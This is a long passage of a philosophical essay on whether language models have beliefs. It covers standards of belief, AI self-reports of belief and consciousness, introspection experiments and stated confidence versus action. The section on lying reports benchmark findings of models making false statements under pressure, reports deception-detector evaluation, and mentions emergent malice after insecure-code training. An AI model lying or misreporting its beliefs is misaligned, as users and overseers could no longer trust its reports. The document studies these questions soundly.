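Most theories of belief require a subject to act on what it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models have robust internal representations, but consider it an open question whether they have robust dispositions to act.

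They don't think a lack of limbs settles whether language models can act. Some models control robots, such as Google's PaLM-E, which can find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up. And a person who did everything by text message would still have beliefs and desires. Coding agents are the best evidence that models can act in the required sense. A coding agent breaks a task into parts, edits several files, runs tests and changes its plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believed the error was in one file, then found that it was in another.

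Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications: an agent's goals come from its user's instructions, many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and their behaviour reflects several layers of training and prompting that may conflict. The first two seem like weak reasons to deny that agents have beliefs. An accountant has beliefs about a client's tax return even though the client chose the task, and a patient who forgets each day overnight still has beliefs during the day. Agents that keep files between sessions, like those in Smallville, also have a kind of memory. The third complication is more serious, because competing tendencies may not produce a stable goal.

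Goldstein and Levinstein see instability as the biggest threat. A slight change in a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see its outputs as different means to one end. They consider two replies. One is that each session produces a separate agent, so an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another instance wrote the day before. The other is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and outputs different things to different users without believing all of them.

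The second reply needs independent evidence, since anyone could use it to explain away any inconsistency. The first fits better with how people talk about agents, and it treats the instance as the one that has the beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's results also weaken the objection, because their strongest models made much the same decision however the prompt presented it. But giving a consistent answer about one patient is much easier than keeping the same goal over weeks of work.

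### Going over to look

In 2022 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that he was making a point about how to use words, though many readers thought he meant that no system built on such a model could have beliefs. He thinks the word "belief" is most naturally used about people and other animals, whose behaviour changes when they find things out, and that it should be used more cautiously the less a system resembles them.

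Shanahan arranges systems by how cautious we should be about saying they have beliefs. The bare model, which only predicts the next fragment of text, calls for the most caution. Shanahan accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in it, but finds it misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs. A chatbot does behave, and it is natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT thinks she wrote a paper that doesn't exist. Saying so helps make sense of what the chatbot outputs next. But a simple chatbot can't check a claim against the world, as a person can by going to see whether a pot across the room is full of water. Models that take images as input come closer to people in this respect, models that can open web pages or run code come closer still, and those that control a robot or a figure in a simulated world come closest.

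Shanahan doesn't say where on this scale the warnings are no longer needed, and the answer may depend on the proposition. A coding agent can check whether a file exists by looking in the folder, and change its plan if the file is missing. This has the same structure as the scene with the pot, although the agent couldn't check the pot itself. So an agent might meet the standard for beliefs about files but not for beliefs about water.

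Some critics doubt that a model trained only on text can represent physical objects at all. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a brilliant octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argue that when an islander describes a new catapult, the octopus won't know what she is talking about. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Representing something also doesn't always require direct contact with it. For example, a barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm didn't cause the reading; a fall in air pressure caused both.

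### Norms and felt conviction

Some philosophers think belief essentially involves norms, such as the norm that one ought to believe only what is true. Hernandez Flowerman argues that if they are right, language models cannot have beliefs, because of how they work. Her argument applies to any view on which belief has norms, even if it has them only as a trivial matter of definition.

Grace Helton's work suggests a more specific version, which Goldstein and Levinstein set out:

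1. A subject believes p only if it ought to give up p in response to strong evidence against it.
2. A subject ought to do something only if it can.
3. So a subject believes p only if it can give up p in response to strong evidence against it.

An instance of a language model can learn from the text in its context window. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that it might therefore have beliefs that it is currently using, even if the information stored in the model's weights doesn't count as belief because it never changes.

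A model can be obliged to revise its states only if it is able to, but this ability doesn't show that it has the obligation. A program that corrects spelling can also change its output, and it has no obligations. Hofweber and colleagues argue that training a model to give truthful answers gives its states the purpose of being true. Such training may be enough if belief requires only that a false state be defective. But if belief requires that the subject itself be open to criticism, someone still has to explain how a model could deserve criticism rather than repair.

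The question is even harder if belief requires felt conviction. People have beliefs while asleep or thinking about something else, so the requirement can only be that a proposition would feel true if the subject considered it. Whether a language model could meet it depends on whether the model has any experiences. If belief requires consciousness, someone who gives a model a 10% chance of being conscious can give it at most a 10% chance of having beliefs, however well it predicts, plans and revises. Smolin and Wilder's experiment couldn't change that limit, because its results would have been the same whether or not the models felt anything.

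### "It only predicts the next word"

Some sceptics try to settle the matter without choosing a standard. They argue either that models fail too many easy tests to have minds, or that the way models work rules out beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism*, by Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street, replies to both arguments.

The first argument is that a model lacks an ability if it fails a task that the ability should make easy. But a failure can have other causes. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the problem was more in how they perceived the word than in how they reasoned. People also make predictable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes that they have no beliefs about the Bible.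 This reply wouldn't excuse a model that failed at almost everything, and the four authors accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would count against it.

The second argument appeals to how models work or how developers trained them. If a model only multiplies matrices, or only predicts the next word, beliefs may seem to add nothing to an explanation of what it does. But a description of someone's neurons doesn't usually rule out the explanation that she took an umbrella because she thought it would rain. Predicting words can also require reasoning. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to get the logic right or have memorised the answer. And "it predicts the next word" fits every possible output, so it doesn't help anyone predict which questions the model will get right.

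The authors think the debunking argument may work for a model's descriptions of feelings. Its training text contains many such descriptions, which would explain why it outputs similar ones whether or not it feels anything. This is one reason they are more cautious about consciousness than about belief. Shevlin draws a related distinction in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026). He calls belief and desire "shallow" concepts because whether a system has them depends relatively little on how it works inside, while "deep" concepts do depend on this. If he is right about belief, learning that a model multiplies matrices shouldn't change anyone's view of whether it has beliefs.

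These replies defeat a general objection to ascribing beliefs to models, but they don't show that models meet any particular standard. *Deflating Deflationism* offers a standard based on Fodor's theory, on which a subject has an "F-belief" if it has an internal state with the right content and the right causes and effects. The paper holds that F-beliefs would be real mental states, even if human beliefs involve more. Someone who requires more for belief could accept that a model has F-beliefs and still deny that it has beliefs.

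### Weights, instance or persona

So far "the model" has stood for whatever might have the beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons. The abstract model is a mathematical function that doesn't change during a conversation and can behave very differently from one conversation to another. The hardware doesn't fit either, because a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip handles many conversations at once.

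People often deal with entities spread over many machines, even if such entities may sound unreal. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's example of an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on computers around the world and still has definite contents. In the terms used here, the obvious candidate for such an entity is the instance. Chalmers prefers the whole conversation thread, because a service may switch models partway through and he wants to say that the user is still talking to the same thing.

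Jonathan Birch doubts that a conversation with a language model has any lasting subject. He argues that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of processing to the next, which is too little to make the steps stages of one mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores intermediate results for each fragment of text and uses them later. In Llama 3 70B, 64,000 of these connections link the prediction made at the 101st fragment to earlier fragments. Birch could answer that a computer can delete these results and recompute them from the transcript and the weights, so they add no information. But a model with different weights would compute different results from the same transcript, so Beckmann and Butlin have a reason to prefer the instance to the thread as the lasting subject when a service switches models.

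The believer could also be a persona, a character with fairly stable traits that a model can adopt. A model trained to write insecure code may start to behave maliciously in unrelated conversations, as though it had taken on a general character. Researchers have also found patterns in models' activations that correspond to such traits. A persona could be a believer within one instance, or a single believer that appears in every instance where the model adopts it. Beckmann and Butlin think both views are serious rivals to the view that the instance is the believer.

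Suppose a user asks a helpful assistant to play a medieval astronomer, and it outputs "The Sun goes round the Earth." If the instance is the believer, it has either contradicted itself or merely acted a part. If personas are believers, the astronomer might believe this while the assistant doesn't. But anyone could then explain every contradiction by inventing another persona, so researchers need to identify personas by something other than their contradictions, such as those patterns of activation.

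Smolin and Wilder measured how much instances of one model differ. They took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times. After each piece of reasoning, they asked the model for a probability five times. Differences in reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to a case, and the rest was variation among answers that followed the same reasoning.

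A model's beliefs therefore seem to come partly from its weights and partly from what an instance has already written. Smolin and Wilder could often predict an instance's decisions fairly well from the answers of another instance that had reasoned differently, but they usually did better with answers based on the same reasoning. Even instances with the same reasoning often gave different probabilities, which accounts for the remaining half of the variation. These figures come from two models weaker than the best ones, and they describe only variation within a case, which may be small compared with the differences between patients.

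### Two kinds of dependence on context

People could describe both this result and contextualism by saying that a model's beliefs depend on context, but the two claims are different. Suppose two instances of DeepSeek V3.2 read the same patient's record, reason differently and settle on probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 for kidney disease. A doctor who uses one standard throughout can truly say that the second instance is more confident than the first that the patient has kidney disease, because the subject has changed.

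In other cases the subject stays the same and the standard changes. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts a talk in which the speaker was inferring what models value from their reported beliefs and decisions. An audience member objected to the word "beliefs" because it isn't clear that models have beliefs as people do. The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. Further experiments on how instances differ would not settle this disagreement, because the speaker needed a quantity that would help explain decisions, while the objector wanted a closer likeness to human belief. If a contextualist is right, both could be right about the same instance.

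People who share a standard may also seem to disagree because one means the instance and the other the weights. Beckmann and Butlin allow that no single way of counting the minds in a language model may be right for every purpose, so people might also mean different subjects in different conversations.

The table gives a verdict on each standard for current models, taking the instance as the subject unless it says otherwise.

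| Standard | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the world | Internal states that carry information and affect output | Met, according to Goldstein and Levinstein |
| A marker for truth | Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use | Not established; early probes failed on negations |
| Prediction | One degree of belief that predicts many different answers | Met by the most capable models for single decisions; met poorly by weak ones |
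| Action | Stable dispositions to pursue goals | Open; coding agents are the best evidence in favour |
| Embodiment | Finding things out by engaging with the world | Not met by the bare model; met in part by agents with tools, and more fully by robots |
| Norms | Being answerable to truth and evidence | Disputed; depends on which norm belief involves |
| Felt conviction | Propositions that would feel true on reflection | Unknown, because nobody knows whether models have experiences |

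## Whether an AI's reports of its own beliefs depend on the standard

One user asks a chatbot why it searched for hotels in Paris, and it outputs "I believe that Paris is the capital of France." Another user asks the same model whether there is a mind behind its answers, and it outputs "I have no beliefs." The two reports seem to contradict each other. Before deciding which to trust, we have to ask:

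- what the sentence requires in that conversation,
- whether the model meets the requirement, and
- whether the report depends on this, so that the model would have output something else if the facts about it had been different.

A report can be true and still fail the last test, as when a stopped clock happens to show the right time.

### Two reports and two standards

On a predictive standard, a subject believes p if we can predict a wide range of its answers and decisions by assuming that it does. A stricter standard also requires that p would feel true to the subject if it considered p. Suppose a model meets the predictive standard for many propositions, as the most capable models seem to for single decisions. Suppose also, for the sake of the example, that it has no experiences.

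| Report | Predictive standard | Standard that requires consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| "I believe that Paris is the capital of France" | True | False |
| "I have no beliefs" | False | True |

If the first user's question calls for the predictive standard and the second user's for the stricter one, both reports are true. (If the model does have experiences, the verdicts in the last column could be reversed.)

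A model could believe, on the predictive standard, that it has no beliefs of the kind that require consciousness. Its denial that it has beliefs is self-defeating only if "belief" has the same standard throughout. Clarke relied on the platitude that a sincere speaker believes what she asserts. On a single standard, then, a model with no beliefs couldn't sincerely say that it has none.

Suppose developers have trained the model to output "I have no beliefs" whenever anyone asks. The sentence may be true on the stricter standard, but it is not evidence about whether the model has beliefs, because the model would output it either way. By Bayes' rule, a report should change the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other.

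Someone might start with a 10% chance that the model meets the stricter standard. If training makes the model output the denial 98% of the time whether or not it meets the standard, the chance stays at 10% after the denial. If a model that met the standard would output the denial only 49% of the time, and one that didn't would still output it 98% of the time, the denial halves the odds and the chance falls to about 5%.

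A model's report of a belief can be good evidence even if the model doesn't examine its own workings. People often answer "Do you believe it will rain?" by thinking about the weather, not about themselves. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, mention a theory of this kind from the philosopher Alex Byrne. A model could output "I believe that Paris is the capital" exactly when it would output "Paris is the capital". If the state behind both outputs also guides its searches, the report is good evidence that the model meets the predictive standard. But this procedure would produce the same report whether or not anything felt true to the model, so the report is no evidence about whether the model meets the stricter standard. The procedure also doesn't work for "I have no beliefs", because that sentence doesn't specify a claim for the model to consider.

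### Who sets the standard

When a model reports its own beliefs, it is both ascriber and subject, like the husband in DeRose's bank case. For a contextualist, the conversation still sets the standard, so a user's question can change what the model's answer must meet to be true. A user who asks "What do you believe is causing this error?" wants a report that will help someone fix it. If the user then asks "But do you really believe anything, or does it just come out that way?", conditions that hadn't mattered before become relevant.

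But the user doesn't have complete control over the standard, because the shared stereotype of belief limits which requirements the user can drop, as in the printer example. A human speaker can also resist a change of standard by saying "I didn't mean it that way." A model can output those words, but if setting a standard takes intentions and models have none, the standard depends only on the user and the conversation's shared assumptions.

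The question also enters the context window, so it may change the instance as well as the standard. Suppose a model outputs "I believe that Paris is the capital of France" and then, after a sceptical question, "I don't really believe it." The question may have raised the standard for what counts as belief, or it may have weakened the instance's tendency to treat Paris as the capital. One way to find out is to give the same instance a task that doesn't mention belief, such as booking a hotel in the French capital. If it still searches in Paris, that tendency probably hasn't changed.

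Developers can unintentionally make a model give false reports by training it to deny having beliefs in every conversation. The denial will be false whenever the user is using the predictive standard.

No published experiment seems to ask models about their beliefs under different definitions of "belief". *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) varies what models output about their consciousness and then asks, among other things, whether they believe ghosts exist. It doesn't define "believe" in that question, and the answer options run from "Definitely does not exist" to "Definitely does exist", so a model can answer by considering only whether ghosts exist. A better test would state the predictive standard in one prompt, the stricter standard in another, and a standard that no text-only model could meet, such as having seen Paris, in a third.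 If the answers didn't follow the stated standards, we could hardly treat them as reports about any particular one.

### Where the reports come from

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced models' statements about themselves back through their training. She examined 66 stages of initial training and about 90,000 continuations from two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published intermediate versions and training text. The stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the huge body of text used for initial training, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers chose later. Training on those dialogues made the models refer to themselves in the first person as AIs by default, and training on preferred answers then suppressed the remaining claims to have a mind.

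Šekrst holds that a self-report is evidence for what it reports only if it is about the system that produces it and depends on the state it describes. None of the models she studied met both conditions. When she asked one to write its own diary, it described a typical human day. She applies the same conditions to denials, so a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. Her largest model has 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the assistants most people use, and she doesn't claim that her results settle anything about those assistants.

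A self-report can be informative even if the speaker learned it from chosen examples. Children learn to say "I believe" from adults, and their reports are informative if their later use of the phrase depends on what they believe. Reports can reasonably change with the wording of a question, because the correct answers may differ if one version is about feelings and another is about predictions. But Šekrst also found that the models dropped most of their trained self-descriptions when she left out the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, and leaving out those markers doesn't seem to change what "believe" requires.

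Repeating exactly the same question is a cleaner test, because the standard then has no reason to change. The 2026 paper *An Investigation of Model Coherence* found that leading models rarely contradicted themselves in such tests, while models with narrow extra training often took incompatible positions on introspection and other topics. Consistent answers don't show much, since a model reciting a memorised formula would also give them.

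In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked models of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters more than a hundred questions about consciousness. The models consistently denied being sentient. Kaiser and Enderby then used three kinds of classifier, trained on the models' internal activity, to check whether the models internally marked those denials as false, and found no clear evidence that they did. So the models may well believe they aren't sentient, by a standard based on internal states. But training could have produced both the belief and the denials, in which case the belief isn't evidence about whether the models are sentient.

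### Experiments on introspection

If a model has access to its own states, it should be able to report facts about itself that an outsider with the same information would miss. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, although it did poorly when the behaviour involved a long output, such as a story. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) asked 21 open models for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared these with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models', according to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models*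 (2026).

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's reports depend on its internal state by changing that state and checking whether the report changed. He points out that a model might correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" only because developers trained it to, without inspecting its internal state. To avoid this problem, he recorded a model's activity when it was asked about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before writing the word and correctly named the concept.

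Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best settings, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The same injections didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection.

In another test, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity, it accepted the word as intended. Its report about its intention therefore depended on its internal activity, which an experimenter could easily alter.

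In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B's results varied with where in the network they made the injection. It detected the injection up to 53.9% of the time but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliably detecting what it is. Injections also made Qwen report other things, such as feeling as though it had hands, which it did 29% of the time at one setting.

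Other results are more favourable. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B detected injections of 500 concepts 38.2% of the time on average. For the concepts it detected most reliably, it named the concept correctly in about two-thirds of detections. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers removed the injection before asking the question, so the text was the same with or without it. Some of the model's responses still carried information about which concept they had injected.

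But a model that notices the concept "bread" hasn't reported a belief, because a concept can't be true or false. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues that comes closer to belief. In it, a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt contains evidence that it is Rome. The researchers measured the strength of each "belief" inside the model, sorted the results into three groups, and tested whether the model could predict the group after seeing examples. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time about the strength of the original belief and 54% about the one suggested by the prompt. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers given only representations of the words "France" and "Rome", and these scored 50% and 55%. The model could therefore have worked out its answers from the question, without access to the internal conflict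 between the two beliefs.

They also compared injections with prompts that used ordinary text to push the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these prompts for injections, even after being told the difference. Singh and colleagues think introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its states as its own. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too high could detect injections reliably without representing its states this way. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, interpreting its results as showing that a model processes information about its internal state before answering.

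A belief report can be evidence without introspection in this strong sense, as long as it depends reliably on whatever the standard requires. A thermometer's reading, for example, is evidence about the temperature even though the thermometer doesn't represent itself as measuring anything. One suitable test, proposed in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), is to check whether a model's decision and its report about the decision share the same computation. On the predictive standard, a positive result would be good evidence that the report can be trusted. If the standard requires consciousness, nobody knows which computation to look for.

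### Stated confidence and action

A model that gives a 70% probability of rain is also reporting a belief, and researchers can compare that number with how the model acts. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then offered each model a bet at the market's odds. If a model has given an event a 60% probability and the market's odds imply 45%, the model should bet that the event will happen.

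Each model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Most of the models bet correctly on a fair coin, so the stronger ones understood the task. Their bets went the same way 85% to 90% of the time under two different betting goals, so the bets weren't random. The models saw the market's odds only when betting, and might have treated them as evidence. That would justify moving their estimates towards the market's, but not past it, so it wouldn't explain betting on the opposite side.

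Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, designed a test that doesn't depend on knowing what a model wants. They gave GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout 200 cases from each of four medical tasks, with five repetitions. In one context window they asked for the probability that the patient had a condition, and in another they asked the model to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability p contains everything the model has worked out about the patient's condition θ, its action a should add nothing:

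a ⊥ θ | p

This means that, among patients with the same stated probability, we can't learn anything more about who is ill from the model's action. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of being ill but diagnoses only 40 of them. If those 40 turn out to be ill more often than the other 60, its decisions contain information that is missing from the stated probability.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though mostly by small margins. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 15% on average for Llama, and by 5% or 6% for the others. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether higher stated probabilities moved the models towards actions that suit a sick patient. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker version of this condition, and one failed.

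Some of the missing information may come from using two instances. They reason slightly differently, so the second one's decision is partly a second opinion, and two opinions usually predict better than one even if both are honest. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* also found that stated probabilities are good measurements of belief in capable models, though the models don't always apply them to decisions as instructed.

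Misleading evidence can make what models do and what they report differ much more. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), adding fabricated evidence about unpredictable events made models 48 percentage points more likely to commit to an answer, while their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%. The models had become much more confident judged by their actions, but their confidence had hardly changed judged by their reports. Even when a model acts in line with its stated probabilities, those probabilities can be badly wrong, as *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out.

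### Whether a model lied

On the usual definition, a speaker lies if she asserts something she believes to be false, intending her listener to accept it. So whether a model has lied depends partly on what counts as believing something. If belief requires consciousness and the model isn't conscious, it can mislead people but can't lie.

*The MASK Benchmark* sets a standard for belief in order to count lies. Researchers put a model under pressure to make a false statement, for example by telling it to write publicity for an organisation that the facts would embarrass. Then they ask about the same fact neutrally in three separate prompts. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count a contradictory statement made under pressure as a lie. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having "no belief"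 about the matter, so it can't have lied about it.

Among the early-2025 models in the study's main ranking, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been a lie, its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the labels, but GPT-4o may only have compared its earlier statement with the facts, as a reader of the transcript could.

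A model's honesty score is the share of examples in which it doesn't lie. A model that never answered consistently would therefore get a perfect score, because it would be counted as having no beliefs to lie about. If the standard for belief were looser and required only two matching answers out of three, some of the same transcripts could count as lies.

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why this matters for safety. A deception detector is meant to warn people when an AI system is strategically trying to give them false beliefs. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the labels depend on what the system believes and intends. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without thinking about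 what its owner will believe. Similarly, a model could have a trained habit of giving one kind of user wrong answers without thinking about what that user will believe.

Role-play makes the labels uncertain in another way. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent whose president asks whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that they were, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. The answer would count as a lie under MASK. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the scene to be real. When they told it to stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

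They got a different result when they told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. It usually kept identifying itself as Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing, although convincing evidence could change its answer. They think the instructions had really changed its belief. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake by that instance. A researcher who judged the instance by the belief Gemini expresses in a neutral conversation would call the same statement a lie. Both labels can rest on the same definition of belief, but one applies it to the instance and the other to Gemini in a neutral conversation, so agreeing on a definition wouldn't be enough to settle which label is right. Asking the instance more questions may not help either, because a model that is keeping up a lie will probably lie in those answers too.

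An agreed definition would not let developers guarantee honesty either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines an honest agent as one that accurately reports its beliefs, and proves that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce one, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that outputs what its evaluators would judge true gets the same rewards in training as an honest one. The two agents give different answers only later, on questions where the evaluators would be wrong.

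### Stating the standard

Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, sees no way to study models' beliefs without specifying some normative standard. Researchers could state with every claim which standard they are using and what they mean by "the model", since people may use that phrase differently. For example, a researcher would write that an instance of Gemini contradicted the answers other instances consistently gave when nobody was pressing them, rather than that "Gemini lied about the documents".

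The longer sentence is easier to check, and someone who thinks belief requires consciousness can accept it. But it loses much of the usefulness of the word "belief", because readers can expect only what the stated standard mentions, unless someone has shown that other things usually go with it. Most speakers also couldn't say which standard they are using, and any statement of it will contain words such as "asserts" and "guides", whose standards may shift.

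If a chatbot stated its standard for belief after every "I believe", users would soon stop reading the qualification, and developers could train the model to output it whether or not it was accurate. It would make more sense to save the qualification for questions about the model itself. A user who asks where to stay in Paris doesn't need it, but one who asks whether the model has beliefs needs to know which standard the answer is based on. Researchers who accuse a model of lying should also state the standard, along with the prompts they used to establish what it believed.

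## Rival explanations of the shifting verdicts

Ana says the model in her agent believes Paris is the capital of France, and Ben says it doesn't. On a contextualist view, both are right because their conversations set different standards for "believes". The word might instead have several meanings, Ana might be speaking loosely, or one speaker might be wrong.

### Two senses of "belief"

It is an accident that English uses "bank" for both a business and the side of a river. The meanings of "healthy" are connected, since a healthy diet is one that helps to keep people healthy. Linguists call this polysemy. Marcus, in *‘Belief’ and Belief*, argues that "belief" is polysemous and has at least two senses:

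- In the first, S believes p if and only if, for all S knows, S knows p.
- In the second, S believes p if and only if S bases her thought and action on p while believing, in the first sense, that she doesn't know it.

In a courtroom exchange that Marcus invents, Jana says she fired a gun only to scare someone, because she believed it was empty. The prosecutor asks why, if she merely believed this, she didn't double-check. Jana answers that she had no doubts, because she had just carefully examined a gun, which turned out not to be the one she fired. The prosecutor took "believed" in the second sense, but Jana meant the first. If the word had only one sense, she would have had nothing to clear up.

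These two senses differ in how sure the subject is, but Ana and Ben aren't disagreeing about that. Marcus also thinks that "belief" means something different for people and for animals. Suppose a woman and a dog both go to the door because they believe that Jones is home. Marcus compares their beliefs to the tails of a rat and a toy rat. Even if someone glued a real rat's tail to the toy, the tail wouldn't be a working part of a living animal, so the toy wouldn't have a tail in the same sense. Similarly, the two beliefs wouldn't be the same even if the brain processes behind them were similar. The woman understands that if Jones is home, it is false that he isn't, and she can make up her mind by considering which is true. In Marcus's view, this rationality transforms the whole mind, rather than adding an ability to a mind like the dog's.

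Marcus supports this with an argument about doubt. A man who wants to see the view may stay back from a cliff edge because he isn't sure the fence would hold, or because of a fear he knows is irrational. A dog may stay out of a yard where its bone is buried because it fears the neighbour's rottweiler, but Marcus denies that it could stay out because it recognises that its evidence about the bone is weak. He then argues that if people can doubt their beliefs and put those doubts into words, the beliefs must also be things they can put into words.

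The chimpanzees are a problem for this argument because they seemed to recognise, without words, that they might have guessed wrong. Marcus could answer that chimpanzees may be rational, since his theory doesn't specify which creatures are. But then the two senses don't separate people from animals, and the theory doesn't settle which sense applies to a language model. A model can easily output "Paris is the capital, but I might be wrong." Ana and Ben's colleagues would be arguing partly about whether the model understands what it would be to be wrong.

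### Thick and thin belief

Michael, a politician, can explain exactly why helping the poor is good for everyone. On the day of a crucial vote on an aid bill, he does nothing to support it, though he could easily have helped. Does he believe the bill is important? Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2013), in *Belief through thick and thin*, think the question is hard because people have two categories of belief. A thin belief requires only that the subject represent a proposition p as true and store it as information. A thick belief also involves emotion or motivation, such as being glad that p or promoting a cause that makes sense given p. Michael has the thin belief but seems to lack the thick one.

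The distinction could explain the results of an experiment by Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel. In their story, Kate has studied hard for a history exam, but she panics when a question asks what year Queen Elizabeth died. She can't recall the date, so she guesses "1603", which is right. In one group of participants, 87% said that Kate knew the date, but in another group only 37% said she believed that Elizabeth died in 1603. This is puzzling because almost all philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it. Buckwalter and colleagues answer that knowledge requires only thin belief, while the participants took the question to be about thick belief. In three experiments of their own, they found that people seem to accept that knowledge requires thin belief.

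David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer thought instead that the question made people look for a belief in Kate's conscious mind, which had gone blank, although she could still have had the belief the way a sleeping person does. When they put both questions to the same participants, more than half still said that Kate knew the date but didn't believe it, so the result doesn't depend on comparing different groups.

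Buckwalter and colleagues suggest that it is odd to say a very simple organism or a computer "believes" something, but much less odd to say it "on some level thinks" so. Ana might then be ascribing a thin belief while Ben denies a thick one. This fits Ben only roughly, because he requires the model to be sincere and steady, not to have feelings about Paris. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* uses the same distinction to argue that a long dispute about whether moral beliefs motivate people rests on an ambiguity.

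Other experiments suggest that people ascribe more than one kind of belief to each other. Suppose Jane has studied American politics and concludes that a Republican will win the next election. Jack says the same, but mainly out of loyalty to his political group. In *Evidence for multiple kinds of belief in theory of mind*, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo tested whether people treat such beliefs differently, in three studies with 1,843 American adults. As predicted, participants were more likely to describe a belief like Jane's with a probability and the word "thinks". They were more likely to see a belief like Jack's as all or nothing and a matter of choice, and to describe it with the word "believes". They also drew different conclusions about the believers' values and behaviour.

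Earlier research found that English speakers tend to say someone "believes" that Jesus turned water into wine but "thinks" that the wine is a merlot. Levy argues that such differences in wording come from what the attitudes are about, not what kind they are. Levy's account can't explain all of Vesga and colleagues' results, because the pattern remained when the content of the belief and the believer's certainty were the same.

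None of this shows that "believes" has one meaning for people and another for dogs. A contextualist could also say that a story about a nervous examinee makes confidence matter more than usual. But given these results, surveys of opinions about AI should try both "believes" and "thinks". If "believes" suggests loyalty or conviction, people may refuse to say that a model believes Paris is the capital of France and still agree that it thinks so.

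### Loose speech

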